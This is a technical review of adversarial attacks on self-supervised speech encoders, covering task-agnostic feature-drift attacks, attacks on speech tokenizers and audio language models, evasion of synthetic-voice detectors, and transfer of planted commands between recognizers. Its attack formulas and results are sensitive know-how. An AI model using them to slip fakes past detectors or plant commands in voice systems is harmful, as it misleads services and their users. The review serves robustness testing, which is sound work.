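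Xie and colleagues suspect that wav2vec 2.0's contrastive training produces features whose weak directions other models share, but they did not test this. The asymmetry comes almost entirely from the settings without delay, where the averages are 14.7% and 7.5%, compared with 9.1% and 8.2% with a one-second delay. The fixed perturbation, made for wav2vec 2.0, also gave HuBERT an average WER of 8.5%, so much of the transferred effect does not depend on the utterance. None of the perturbations noticeably affected Whisper's small model, whose average WER rose by at most about half a percentage point.

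## Testing a shared encoder when the downstream task is unknown

Most attacks on fine-tuned recognizers use the whole system, including the layer that scores letters. A company can keep much of that system private by freezing a public encoder and training its own heads for tasks it never announces. An attacker can still download the encoder, so a tester needs to know how much damage an attacker could do with the encoder alone. That depends partly on how far the attacker can move the features and partly on whether moving them changes the heads' outputs.

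### Every head reads the same features

In the SUPERB protocol of Yang and colleagues, all heads share one frozen encoder. A perturbation that changes the encoder's layer outputs therefore changes the input to every head that processes the recording, whether the head transcribes the words or identifies the speaker, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a task. The same would be true of a service that runs several heads on one encoder.

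How much of the change reaches a particular head depends on its layer weights. If the perturbation changes the output of layer l by Δh_l, the head's fused input changes by

Δz = α₁Δh₁ + α₂Δh₂ + … + α_LΔh_L

A change in the top layers alone would hardly affect a speaker head, which relies on the bottom layers, but it would affect an emotion head. *DC-Spin* (2024), a paper on converting speech into discrete units, found that emotion recognition relies on the top layers in HuBERT Base models. An attacker who targets a single layer must therefore guess the task. Attacking all the layers together removes the need to guess, but uses some of the perturbation budget on layers that the head barely uses.

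### Attacking the average of the layers

The first published attack of this kind on SUPERB-style systems came from Wu and colleagues. Their limited-knowledge attacker starts by running the clean recording x through the encoder and averaging all the layers with equal weights:

m(x) = (h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_L(x)) / L

The attacker then does the same for the perturbed recording and uses signed gradient steps, as in PGD, to push the two averages further apart:

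δ ← clip( δ + η · sign(∇ ‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖), −ε, ε )

η is the step size, and the clipping keeps each sample within ε of its original value. The formula uses no transcript, label or head, so the same code works for every task.

Equal weights are a sensible guess when the true weights are unknown, but they don't give the worst case. The attack averages the layers before it measures the distance, so opposite changes in two layers cancel out, even though a head that relies on one of them would receive a large change. Layers with large feature values also count for more. A tester can check for both problems with little extra effort by also running a version that measures the distance in each layer separately, scales it by the size of that layer's features and adds up the results.

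### What the encoder alone was worth

Wu and colleagues attacked frozen wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT encoders with heads for nine SUPERB tasks. They selected 100 recordings and repeated the experiment three times. For comparison they added Gaussian noise with the same noise-to-signal ratio, and they also ran a zero-knowledge attack that computed the perturbation on the other encoder. The results for speech recognition on wav2vec 2.0 were:

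| Perturbation added to the recording | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.5% |
| Computed on the other encoder | 5.5% |
| Computed on wav2vec 2.0 | 19.2% |

The attack used no information about the recognizer's head, but it made the recognizer get about one word in five wrong. Accuracy on intent classification, the task of identifying what a speaker is asking for, fell from 100% to 55.7%. The test used 300 recordings, so the 55.7% figure is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

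The perturbation computed on the other encoder caused less than a third as many errors as the one computed on the target encoder, though still about ten times as many as Gaussian noise. Knowing the head also helps the attacker. Mousavi and colleagues found that frozen encoders fail almost completely at 30 dB when the attacker has both the encoder and the head.

Wu and colleagues showed that one method of perturbing audio works without task information, but they didn't quite show one perturbed recording breaking many systems at once. SUPERB tests recognition on audiobooks, intents on recorded commands, speakers on interview clips and emotions on acted dialogue, so they had to compute different perturbations for most of the tasks. Since the method ignores the task, a single perturbed file should also affect several heads, but a tester of a multi-task service should measure that directly by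 running all the heads on the same perturbed files.

### Which recordings, and how loud

Wu and colleagues say they selected their 100 recordings at random, but nearly all the clean scores are perfect, which is suspicious. On the full test sets, Yang and colleagues measured a WER of 6.4% for wav2vec 2.0 Base (4.8% with a language model) and an intent accuracy of 92.4%. At that accuracy, the chance of classifying all 100 random commands correctly is about 1 in 2,900. The transcripts of 100 random LibriSpeech sentences, at about 20 words each, would contain around 100 wrong words.

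Wu and colleagues probably drew their samples from recordings that the clean system had already handled correctly. Many attack studies do this to separate the errors an attack causes from those the system makes anyway. The 55.7% would then be the share of correct answers that survive the attack, rather than the accuracy on all commands. If the commands that the clean system gets wrong stay wrong under attack, accuracy on the full test set would be about 0.924 × 0.557, or 51%.

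In speech recognition, testing only on sentences that the recognizer transcribes perfectly probably makes the attack look weaker. Those sentences tend to be clear, and noisy or unusual speech may be easier to disrupt. A tester should either draw recordings at random and report clean and attacked scores side by side, or state that the sample contains only correctly transcribed sentences.

The loudness of the perturbations is harder to pin down. Wu and colleagues report noise-to-signal ratios between 0.67 and 0.71, but they give no unit or formula, and their conference poster doesn't either. The possible readings differ enormously:

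| Meaning of 0.67 to 0.71 | Equivalent SNR |
|---|---|
| Decibels | about −0.7 dB |
| Ratio of energies | 1.5 to 1.7 dB |
| Ratio of amplitudes | 3.0 to 3.5 dB |
| Ratio of energies, in percent | 21.5 to 21.7 dB |
| Ratio of amplitudes, in percent | 43.0 to 43.5 dB |

The listening test rules out the first three. Wu and colleagues used an XAB test, in which a listener hears a genuine and a perturbed recording and says which one matches a third. Five listeners judged 36 pairs each and were right 106 times out of 180 (58.89%). If the noise had been nearly as loud as the speech, they would have been right almost every time.

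It is hard to choose between the last two readings. The listening test fits 43 dB better, because noise 22 dB below the speech is usually easy to hear in a side-by-side comparison unless the attacker hides it under louder sounds. However, the 19 points of damage that Wu and colleagues report suggest 22 dB, since they would fall between the 20 and 30 dB results in GRIDS for the feature attack on wav2vec 2.0. The recognizers and sentences were different, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter, and their attack would have to be run again to compare it with one at a stated SNR.

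Wu and colleagues conclude from the listening test that their perturbed recordings are hard to tell from genuine ones. That is fair, but listeners did slightly better than chance. If all 180 answers had been independent guesses, 106 or more would be correct only about 1% of the time. With just five listeners, the test is also weak evidence of how well people with good hearing or good headphones would do.

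### When a shift in the features becomes a wrong answer

An attack like Wu and colleagues' maximizes the representation drift and hopes that errors will follow. Whether they do depends on the head. The simplest case is SUPERB's linear head, which gives each answer a score based on e, the time-averaged features:

g(e) = w · e + b

The weights w show how much each feature counts towards that answer. If the perturbation turns e into e′, the score changes by

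g(e′) − g(e) = w · (e′ − e)

When the downstream task uses a linear classifier with weight vector w, a shift in the encoder's output changes the classifier's score by the length of w times the length of the shift times the cosine of the angle between them. A shift at a right angle to w leaves the score the same, however large it is, because the cosine is zero, but a small shift along w can change the classifier's answer.

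The same reasoning shows when the head's decision flips. Suppose the head prefers answer A to answer B by a margin M. It switches to B when

(w_B − w_A) · (e′ − e) > M

If a linear downstream classifier with class weights w_A and w_B scores class A above class B by M, the shortest shift in the encoder's features that closes this gap has length M / ‖w_B − w_A‖ and points along w_B − w_A. In a space of 768 features, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one typically has a magnitude of about 1/√768, or 3.6%. A shift in a random direction would therefore typically need to be about 28 times as long to have the same effect on the scores.

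That factor of 28 shows roughly how much knowing the head could help an attacker, but it exaggerates the real advantage. An attacker can only reach shifts that some small change to the audio produces. The shifts that an encoder attack finds also aren't random, because an encoder trained to represent speech probably reacts most strongly along directions that carry information about the speech, which heads use. Wu and colleagues' results suggest a good deal of overlap, because an attack that ignored the head still flipped almost half of the intent classifications.

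Averaging over time further weakens the link between feature drift and task error. If a perturbation pushes the features of one frame one way and those of the next frame the opposite way, both frames drift far but their average hardly moves. A frame-by-frame distance therefore counts drift that has little effect on a head that averages over time. A speech recognition head keeps the frames separate, so a shift that cancels out in the average can still change a word.

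### Where a sound falls matters more than how far it moves the features

The best evidence that drift and damage don't always match comes from tests with ordinary sounds instead of attacks. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, tested eight frozen encoders: two sizes of HuBERT, three versions of WavLM, a noise-robust wav2vec 2.0 Large and two sizes of Whisper. They trained SUPERB heads on clean audio for intent classification, emotion recognition, speaker verification and speech recognition, then added white noise and six recorded sounds (church bells, a hand saw, sheep, insects, a ticking clock and breaking glass) to the test recordings.

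Each sound appeared throughout the recording, only while someone was speaking, or only in the pauses. Kovalev and Manocha set its loudness relative to the speech, measuring the speech only where someone is speaking and the sound only where it is active. A sound at 20 dB is therefore equally loud wherever it appears. They measured drift as the cosine distance between the clean and the perturbed features, averaged over time at the last layer. This distance is zero when the two vectors point the same way and one when they are at right angles.

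When the sounds ran through the whole recording, drift predicted damage well. Kovalev and Manocha ranked the seven sounds by drift and by how much they reduced performance on each task, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Averaged over the four tasks, the correlation was 0.81 at 20 dB, 0.86 at 10 dB and 0.88 at 0 dB. A simpler measure, the share of time the sound is present, had a correlation of only 0.65 to 0.70.

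Greater drift no longer meant greater harm when the same sound was moved between speech and pauses. At 30 dB, a sound in the pauses caused more drift than the same sound during speech for nearly every combination of sound and encoder. Yet sounds during speech usually did more harm to intent recognition, speaker verification and speech recognition. At 20 dB, sounds that were present most of the time raised the word error rate by 5.6 percentage points when they overlapped the speech and by 0.5 points when they fell in the pauses.

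Sounds added to pauses probably harm speech recognition less mainly because pauses contain no words to get wrong. Adding a saw sound to near-silence changes the features of those frames a great deal, but a recognizer only has to keep outputting blanks there. Emotion recognition fits this explanation, because placement mattered much less. At 20 dB, speech was the more harmful place in only 28 of 49 combinations of sound and encoder. Pauses may carry some information about emotion, or the emotion head may weight the frames differently.

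Kovalev and Manocha also measured the drift after each head's own layer fusion, to see whether unused layers explained the gap between drift and harm. On intent recognition with white noise at 20 dB, noise in the pauses caused 2.4 times as much drift as noise during speech at the last layer and 1.7 times as much after the fusion, yet noise during speech was still more harmful. The layer weights therefore explain only part of the gap. The linear-head argument, that pause noise shifts the features in directions the heads ignore, could explain the rest. Kovalev and Manocha make this argument themselves but leave testing it, by measuring how the shifts line up with the heads' weights, to later work.

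Sounds added in pauses still changed the features of the speech around them. Kovalev and Manocha found that speech frames whose own stretch of audio contained none of the added sound drifted, on average, about 28% as much as the average over all frames. The effect weakened with distance from the added sound and levelled off after about 200 ms. An attacker who can only tamper with pauses can therefore still change the features of nearby words, though they didn't test how much a computed perturbation could change them.

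### What this means for scoring an attack by drift

All of these sounds were natural, not computed to cause errors. An attack that maximizes drift could be less effective than a natural sound in one respect, because it concentrates on the parts of the audio where drift is easiest to produce. If those are the pauses, much of the perturbation may fall where it changes few answers. Wu and colleagues' clipping rule would not prevent this, since it lets every sample change by the same amount whether or not anyone is speaking.

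A tester can check whether an attack that maximizes drift is wasting energy by running it twice with the same total energy, once over the whole recording and once only during speech. If the speech-only attack causes less drift but more errors, the whole-recording attack wasted some of its energy. Optimizing for drift alone would then make the encoder look more robust than it is, because the reported errors would come from a poorly targeted perturbation.

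Raw drift is also a poor way to compare encoders. Kovalev and Manocha left wav2vec 2.0 Large Robust out of their drift results because its last-layer distances were about a thousand times smaller than those of the other encoders. That difference did not make its features a thousand times more robust in any useful sense, because cosine distance depends on how the features are spread out. If all the features share a large common component, the cosine distance between even unrelated recordings is close to zero.

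Kovalev and Manocha express drift relative to natural variation. They used recordings of 24 actors who repeated the same sentences, and took the distance between two takes of the same sentence, in the same delivery, as the unit. Continuous noise in the pauses moved the features of the five HuBERT and WavLM encoders as much as a second take did when the noise was 24 to 34 dB quieter than the recording's own background, or more than 60 dB below the speech. When the noise was at least 40 dB below the speech, the average loss was less than one point on every task, so drift as large as the difference between two takes can have little effect on performance.

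Drift is useful for a first screening of perturbations that cover the same parts of the recording, where it ranked the natural sounds fairly well. Showing that an attack succeeded or that an encoder is safe requires scores from actual heads. Even when drift is low, a small shift in the right direction is enough to flip an answer.

### Stronger attacks on speech front ends

Later work suggests that Wu and colleagues' numbers are far from the limit of what attacks can achieve. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) attacked speech tokenizers, the front ends that turn audio into features, and usually into a sequence of discrete tokens, for language models. Their attack, T-SemAttack, uses no transcript and no information about the task. It pushes the features of the perturbed audio away from those of the clean audio in four surrogates at once: HuBERT, Whisper's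 encoder, a tokenizer called S3Tokenizer, and a simple hand-designed description of the sound spectrum.

The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features, averaged over frames, instead of using a distance. A hearing model penalizes noise that rises above the masking threshold, and no sample may change by more than about 3% of the full range. After 500 steps, the WER of a HuBERT recognizer on clean English recordings rose from 2.7% to 156.9%. Gaussian noise of slightly greater energy raised it to only 3.2%. HuBERT was one of the surrogates, so the attack had access to the encoder, but it did not use the recognition output.

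The perturbations were loud, with an average SNR of 16 dB, but the damage didn't depend on loudness alone. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues halved the amplitude of their perturbations, making them 6 dB quieter, and HuBERT's WER was still 59%, compared with 193% at full amplitude. Gaussian noise of the same energy produced a WER of 10%, and the same perturbation shifted in time produced 14%. The shifted perturbation had the same loudness and frequencies as the attack, but it did little damage because it no longer lined up with the speech it was computed for.

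They also found that the cosine similarity between HuBERT's clean and perturbed features fell from 0.88 at the input to the transformer to 0.08 at its last layer, where the two sets of features were almost at right angles. The attack might therefore do much less damage to heads that rely on the bottom layers, but the experiment doesn't include any.

Zhang and colleagues connected several tokenizers as front ends to a small language model, trained it on clean spoken commands and tested it on perturbed ones. With StableToken, a tokenizer designed to withstand noise, the score fell from 96.7 to 35.0, compared with 95.4 under Gaussian noise. With XY-Tokenizer, it fell from 92.3 to 23.1, compared with 87.8 under Gaussian noise.

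Counting changed tokens is no better a substitute for task scores than measuring drift in continuous features. Gaussian noise changed 56% of S3Tokenizer's tokens, and the attack changed almost 100%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model may still recover the meaning when many tokens change, as long as the features behind them stay close to the originals.

Four complete audio language models, including Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 3 Flash, had an average WER of 58% on the perturbed speech. Their average answer quality on 100 questions about audio, scored by another language model, fell from 7.58 to 5.48. Zhang and colleagues don't say that any of the four contains a self-supervised encoder, so these results are weaker evidence about wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT than about speech language models in general. The noise was also plainly audible. Twenty listeners rated the sound quality 3.0 on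 average, on a scale from 0 to 5. Zhang and colleagues aim only to keep the speech usable, which suits someone who publishes a recording and wants machines to misinterpret it.

### Detectors of synthetic voices

Among systems known to rely on self-supervised encoders, detectors of synthetic speech and singing provide the clearest recent results. These encoders have become the backbone of modern detectors of faked speech, according to *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (2026). An attacker's obvious motive is to get a fake accepted as genuine.

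Liao, Liu and colleagues (*Escaping the Linearity Trap*, 2026) attacked detectors of synthetic singing without access to them. They built 24 target detectors by combining eight encoders from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and UniSpeech families with three kinds of head. They computed the perturbations on separate detectors, which used wav2vec 2.0 Base and WavLM Large with simple heads and different training data. Their attack, MARS, moves the features of the perturbed audio away from those the fine-tuned encoder produces for the original fake, while keeping them close to those the untouched public encoder produces for that fake.

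MARS made the detectors accept an average of 89.4% of the fakes that they had previously caught. Ordinary PGD, run on the same surrogates, averaged 49%. MARS still averaged 88.9% when the detectors built on the two encoders that the attacker had used were left out. Its weakest result was 55%, against a HuBERT Large detector. At about 24 dB, the perturbations were louder than the usual 30 dB limit allows, but Liao and colleagues confined them to parts of the spectrum where the singing has energy. Twenty listeners with a background in music judged 85% of the clips free of suspicious noise, and heard no difference from the original in 75% of direct comparisons.

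A speech recognizer's transcripts of the original and perturbed singing also differed in only about 2% of the words. A perturbation can therefore ruin one task and leave another almost untouched, as the linear-head argument implies when an attacker chooses the direction of the shift. A service that monitors its transcripts for signs of tampering wouldn't notice this attack on its detector.

These detectors were fine-tuned, so they do not quite match SUPERB's frozen-encoder setup. Liao and colleagues also report success rates close to 100% on versions without fine-tuning, but that number is difficult to interpret. They found that detectors using only the last layer of a frozen encoder had error rates of 51 to 56%, no better than guessing. If a detector is that unreliable, almost any change to the audio may flip its answer.

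The 89.4% is open to a similar but smaller doubt. Liao and colleagues compare MARS with nine other attacks but not with random noise of the same energy. They found that MP3 compression and resampling sometimes increased the attack's success, and suggest that this processing may remove the traces of synthesis that the detectors rely on. Noise might hide some of those traces too. The gap between MARS and PGD shows that the choice of perturbation matters, but without a noise control we don't know how many of the fakes would have passed with random noise alone.

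## Testing whether an attack transfers between models, and whether pretraining is the cause

The attacks on singing detectors used perturbations made on surrogate models, which transferred to detectors the attackers never saw. Until 2022, attacks meant to make a speech recognizer output a particular sentence transferred far less well, and researchers generally thought they needed the target's weights. Olivier and colleagues then produced targeted perturbations that transferred between recognizers built on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and related models, and named self-supervised pretraining as the main cause. The evidence that these perturbations transfer is stronger than the evidence that pretraining is the main cause.

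### More than 250,000 failures

The earlier expectation came from a large test in *SoK* (2020). Abdullah, Warren and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer from Mozilla, on LibriSpeech. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. Olivier and Raj call these models DeepSpeech2, but they were DeepSpeech 0.4.1, a different system.

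Abdullah and colleagues took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 1,000 steps to make the surrogate transcribe each recording as one of eleven phrases, such as "open the door". For many recordings they saved several versions, with perturbations ranging from quiet ones that barely worked to louder ones that made the surrogate very confident. None of the 17,243 perturbed recordings made another copy output the attacker's phrase, and the phrase was not among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts.

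Attacks transferred no better between copies of a model trained from the same seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run and so produce different decision boundaries even when the training recipe is identical. They also made 239,968 adversarial recordings with PGD, and none transferred.

The 17,243 examples come from at most 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase, so they provide less evidence than 17,243 independent examples would. If the combinations were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would still give an attacker almost no chance of success.

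Abdullah and colleagues got attacks to transfer by choosing an easier target. They replaced the phrase with the transcript that the surrogate ranked second, which usually differs from the correct one by a word or two. Quiet perturbations transferred in 6.5% of cases and loud, high-confidence ones in 40%. For the transcript ranked third, the rates were 3% and 31%. Researchers who find no transfer therefore have to report the target sentence and the loudness as well as the models.

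Transfer also depends on the attack. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the conclusion that recognizers are too different for transfer to work, and suggests that the perturbations had overfitted to DeepSpeech. With a method meant to make perturbations more robust, five of ten commands transferred to other models at a moderate SNR. Ten commands are too few to estimate a transfer rate, but the five successes show that targeted transfer is possible.

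Attacks can transfer poorly between denoisers, which clean up noisy speech, as well as between recognizers. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) describes attacks on denoisers with perturbations hidden by auditory masking. They did not transfer between architectures, or even between three versions of one architecture. Perturbations computed on two versions together made the third version's output sound worse but left it intelligible. Earlier work found that audible perturbations do transfer between denoisers, so loudness probably affects transfer there as well.

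### What blocked transfer in small recognizers

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues changed one part of a recognizer at a time to find what limits transfer. Transfer between full-size recognizers stayed at zero whatever they changed, so they built a tiny one with about 250,000 weights that recognized the spoken numbers one to nine, and trained five instances of it.

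The researchers made the attack as favourable to transfer as they could. They penalized loud perturbations but set no limit on loudness, and they kept only examples that the surrogate classified with more than 99% confidence. Still, only 42% of the perturbations made another instance output the attacker's number. The table shows what happened when they changed one thing about this setup.

| Change | Targeted transfer |
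|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trainable layers instead of hand-designed sound features | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of one per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers in a row instead of one | 4% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of audio | 19% |

The drop from 42% to 4% for four numbers is about what chance would produce. If each word transferred independently with a probability of 0.42, all four would transfer 3.1% of the time (0.42⁴). For a 15-word sentence, the probability would be about two in a million. For half of all 15-word sentences to transfer in full, each word would have to transfer about 95% of the time. Targeted transfer between real recognizers therefore requires the surrogate and the target to respond to a perturbation in almost the same way throughout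 the sentence.

The table also suggests that wav2vec 2.0's architecture, rather than its pretraining, could explain what Olivier and colleagues later found. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 learns its features from the raw waveform and usually has no recurrent network, and both properties made the small recognizers easier to attack by transfer.

One experiment counts against this. Abdullah and colleagues trained several recognizers on LibriSpeech with wav2letter, an architecture without a recurrent network, and none of their perturbations transferred. Since wav2letter is convolutional, the result doesn't rule out a weakness specific to transformers, but removing the recurrent network is not enough to make a full-size recognizer vulnerable.

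Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real recognizers would probably stay robust to targeted transfer, because a useful recognizer needs a large vocabulary and has to handle long sentences, and both make such transfer harder. The main exception appeared the same year in a paper Abdullah wrote with Olivier and Raj.

### Perturbations that plant a sentence in an unseen recognizer

Olivier and colleagues designed their attack to avoid overfitting to one model. They looked for a single perturbation δ that makes two surrogates, f₁ and f₂, output the attacker's sentence y, by minimizing the sum of their losses:

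L_CTC(f₁(x + δ), y) + L_CTC(f₂(x + δ), y)

The perturbation had to stay small, at an SNR of about 30 dB. A change that works on only one surrogate lowers only one of the two terms, so minimising the sum favours changes that work on both.

The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps with dropout left on. Dropout switches off random units in a network and is normally used only during training. With dropout on, each step uses a slightly different version of each surrogate, so a perturbation that depends on a few particular units makes little progress.

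Olivier and colleagues used a third recognizer to decide when to stop optimizing, relying only on its output on the perturbed audio and never on its gradients. Extra steps can keep lowering the loss on the surrogates after the perturbation has stopped getting better at fooling other models, and checking a model outside the optimization shows when this happens. Anyone who copies this method should leave the third recognizer out of the final results, because the choice of stopping point favours it.

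Olivier and colleagues perturbed 85 utterances in this way and ran them through a range of public recognizers. Success depended strongly on how each recognizer had been pretrained:

| Pretraining of the recognizer under test | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised, on the same data | 50 to 81% |
| Self-supervised, on other data | about 20% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 6 to 8% |

These scores are not comparable with the zeros reported by Abdullah and colleagues, who counted a success only when the whole phrase came out. Olivier and colleagues use a word-level score. If word errors were independent, only about 4% of 15-word sentences would come out complete at a score of 81%. Errors probably cluster, with some recordings failing badly and others working perfectly, so the real share is likely much higher.

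The lowest scores may be close to zero in practice, because unrelated English sentences share some common words. The score also cannot go below zero, so a bad utterance cannot offset a lucky one. With 85 utterances, a score near 50% is uncertain by up to about 11 percentage points either way, and one near 7% by up to about 5. Small differences between recognizers therefore mean little, but the gap between 50% and 8% is much too large to be due to chance.

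On the recognizers without self-supervised pretraining, the same recordings still had an untargeted success (in effect, the WER) of 63 to 91%. Ordinary noise is an unlikely explanation, since Gaussian noise at 30 dB did not harm the two recognizers in GRIDS. The perturbations therefore ruined the transcripts of every group, and the absence of self-supervised pretraining only stopped the attacker from choosing the output.

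If the result holds up, a company worried about planted commands would have some reason to prefer a recognizer trained without self-supervision, though the switch would do little to prevent unreadable transcripts. A tester who measures only the WER against the correct transcript would miss the one respect in which pretrained recognizers stood out.

### Does pretraining cause the transfer?

The recognizers in the table above differ in more than their pretraining, so the comparison cannot show whether pretraining is the cause. The surrogates were also all pretrained, so a recognizer without self-supervised pretraining might resist the attacks because it is hard to attack in general, or only because it differs from the surrogates.

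Olivier and colleagues ran an ablation in which they varied only the data used for pretraining. They computed perturbations on each speech recognizer (the surrogate) and tested them on the others (the targets). From the results, they concluded that self-supervised pretraining is the main cause of the vulnerability.

The grid's caption swaps the rows and the columns. The numbers that Olivier and colleagues discuss in their text match the grid only if each column is a surrogate and each row is a target. A reader who trusts the caption would confuse evidence that pretraining makes a recognizer a better surrogate with evidence that it makes a recognizer an easier target. If pretraining makes a better surrogate, releasing pretrained models helps attackers whatever recognizer their victims use. If it makes an easier target, the risk falls on the companies that deploy pretrained recognizers.

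The larger problem is that the recognizers Olivier and colleagues trained from scratch were weak, with a WER of 9 to 11% on clean speech. They acknowledge in an appendix that one reached 9.1%, although others had reported 3.0% for such a model, so the training probably went less well than it could have. Abdullah and colleagues list a model's accuracy, and how often two models agree, among the factors already known to affect transfer. A weak recognizer disagrees with the surrogates more often even on clean speech, and might resist a planted sentence for that reason alone.

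Olivier and colleagues responded by testing pretrained recognizers they had fine-tuned on only 1 or 10 hours of transcribed speech. These recognizers also make many errors, but targeted attacks still transferred to them, so a high error rate is not enough to prevent transfer.

That answers only part of the objection, because the two kinds of recognizer are weak for different reasons. A pretrained encoder fine-tuned on one hour of transcribed speech keeps most of the features it learned from unlabelled audio, and mainly lacks training in mapping them to letters. If the attack works through those features, it should still succeed. A recognizer that trained badly from scratch may not have good features at all. The missing control is a recognizer with the same architecture, trained from scratch to a WER of about 3%. If targeted perturbations also failed on that one, the evidence that pretraining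 is the cause would be much stronger.

The effect of the pretraining data also complicates the claim that hiding and predicting audio is enough to create the vulnerability. Targeted success fell from at least 50% to about 20% on recognizers pretrained on other data, while perturbations transferred between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT even though the two learn to predict quite different things. Shared training data may therefore matter more than a shared training method, although the recognizers pretrained on other data may also differ in what they were fine-tuned on.

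The 2022 abstract calls self-supervised pretraining the main cause of transfer. The abstract of the 2023 workshop version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, more cautiously calls it "a major cause", which fits the evidence better. Attacks can also transfer because models share starting weights, which Nafez and colleagues study in private recognizers fine-tuned from a public one. This cannot explain transfer between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which were pretrained separately.

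### The feature-overlap explanation

Olivier and colleagues also offer a reason why pretraining might have this effect. They start from a theory of adversarial examples in image classification, which Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy summarize in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. According to this theory, a classifier relies partly on patterns that help it predict the right answer but that a small change to the input can reverse. An adversarial perturbation changes these patterns, and it works on a second model only to the extent that the second model uses them too.

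It is uncertain whether the theory extends to self-supervised models. Çağatan and colleagues cite work showing that such fragile features are less useful in several kinds of self-supervised learning on images and may not carry over from one way of training to another. This would be consistent with attacks transferring weakly from self-supervised to supervised recognizers, but it also suggests that the theory, which was developed for supervised classifiers, needs testing before anyone applies it to speech encoders.

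A targeted attack needs more overlap between the models than an untargeted one. To make a transcript wrong, an attacker only has to find some pattern that both models use, but planting a specific sentence requires the second model to interpret the changes as the surrogate does for every word.

Olivier and colleagues tested this idea on classifiers for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The attacker had to make k chosen classes rank highest, rather than a single wrong class, so the target became more specific as k grew. With k = 3, there are 120 possible targets. Transfer became harder with more specific targets, as the argument predicts. Sentences are far more specific targets, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 15 words.

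A second experiment used an unusually modest target for speech, the correct transcript with the word "But" in front. This attack transferred in 18% of cases, which agrees with what Abdullah and colleagues saw when they chose the second-ranked transcript as the target. "But" may have been an easy word to add because it commonly starts English sentences, so other words might transfer less often.

Both experiments support the claim that specific targets transfer less well, but neither concerns pretraining. To extend the argument to wav2vec 2.0, Olivier and colleagues claim that self-supervised encoders learn features more similar to one another's than recognizers trained from scratch do. They never measured this similarity, and inferred it from the transfer it was supposed to explain. The claim is plausible, because predicting hidden stretches of speech requires an encoder to capture a great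 deal about the sound, whereas a recognizer trained only on transcripts can learn any features that separate the letters well enough.

Measuring it would be possible. A standard tool is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' features for the same inputs. If X and Y are the feature matrices of two encoders, with one row per audio frame and the average of each column set to zero, then linear CKA is

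CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 if one set of features is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no feature in one set correlates with any feature in the other. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT both produce one vector per 20 ms, so their rows line up without further work. The test would be whether pairs of recognizers with a higher CKA also show more targeted transfer, once accuracy is taken into account.

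*AnchorRep* (2026) correlates the similarity of language models' representations with the transfer of jailbreak prompts between them. In its preparatory measurements, Gemma and Phi-2, which people sometimes group together, had a CKA of only 0.02, while Phi-2 clustered with the Llama models although it is not derived from them. A shared family name is therefore poor evidence that two models have similar features, which would matter when repeating the test on speech encoders. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for speech encoders.

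Even a clear correlation would be incomplete evidence, because CKA measures similarity on ordinary speech, and two encoders that represent it similarly could still react differently to the small changes an attacker makes. A more direct test would be to compute a perturbation on one encoder and check whether it changes the other encoder's features the way a real recording of the attacker's sentence would.

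### What later experiments add

No later work appears to have repeated the targeted experiment with a stronger control, but several papers have tested related forms of transfer. The closest is by Xie and colleagues, who studied untargeted perturbations for live speech. Wav2vec 2.0 was the better surrogate in their experiments, whereas Olivier and colleagues had ranked HuBERT first.

Their results confirm that errors can transfer between the two encoders, but provide little evidence about the cause. Xie and colleagues suggest that the recognizers share weaknesses because both have a convolutional front end on the raw waveform, a CTC output and self-supervised pretraining. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they would have needed a recognizer with the same front end and output but no pretraining. The only other target they tested was Whisper, which differs in all three respects. Their attack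 also caused far less damage than the 63 to 91% that Olivier and colleagues caused even on recognizers without self-supervised pretraining, although Xie and colleagues allowed louder noise. Their attack perturbed only three seconds per utterance and used one surrogate at a time.

*Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence about shared features. The researchers computed perturbations on DeepSpeech2 and also optimized them so that the perturbed audio's features in a self-supervised encoder would resemble those of a real recording of the target sentence. This raised the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 29.5% to 60% on Whisper-large-v3, from 12.5% to 38.5% on Alibaba's commercial recognizer, and from 26% to 62% on iFlytek's. They counted an attack as successful when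 more than half of the characters changed.

Features from the encoders' lower layers worked better than those from the higher layers, and WavLM's features worked best. Jin and colleagues conclude that different recognizers share basic acoustic patterns, while the higher layers depend more on how each model was trained. If so, much of the similarity that helps an attacker might exist without self-supervised pretraining, since DeepSpeech2 and Whisper do not use it. However, the perturbations had SNRs of only about 8 to 15 dB, at which many recognizers struggle even with ordinary noise, and an attack only had to cause wrong characters to succeed. The results are therefore better evidence about untargeted errors than about planting a chosen sentence, as in the 2022 experiment.

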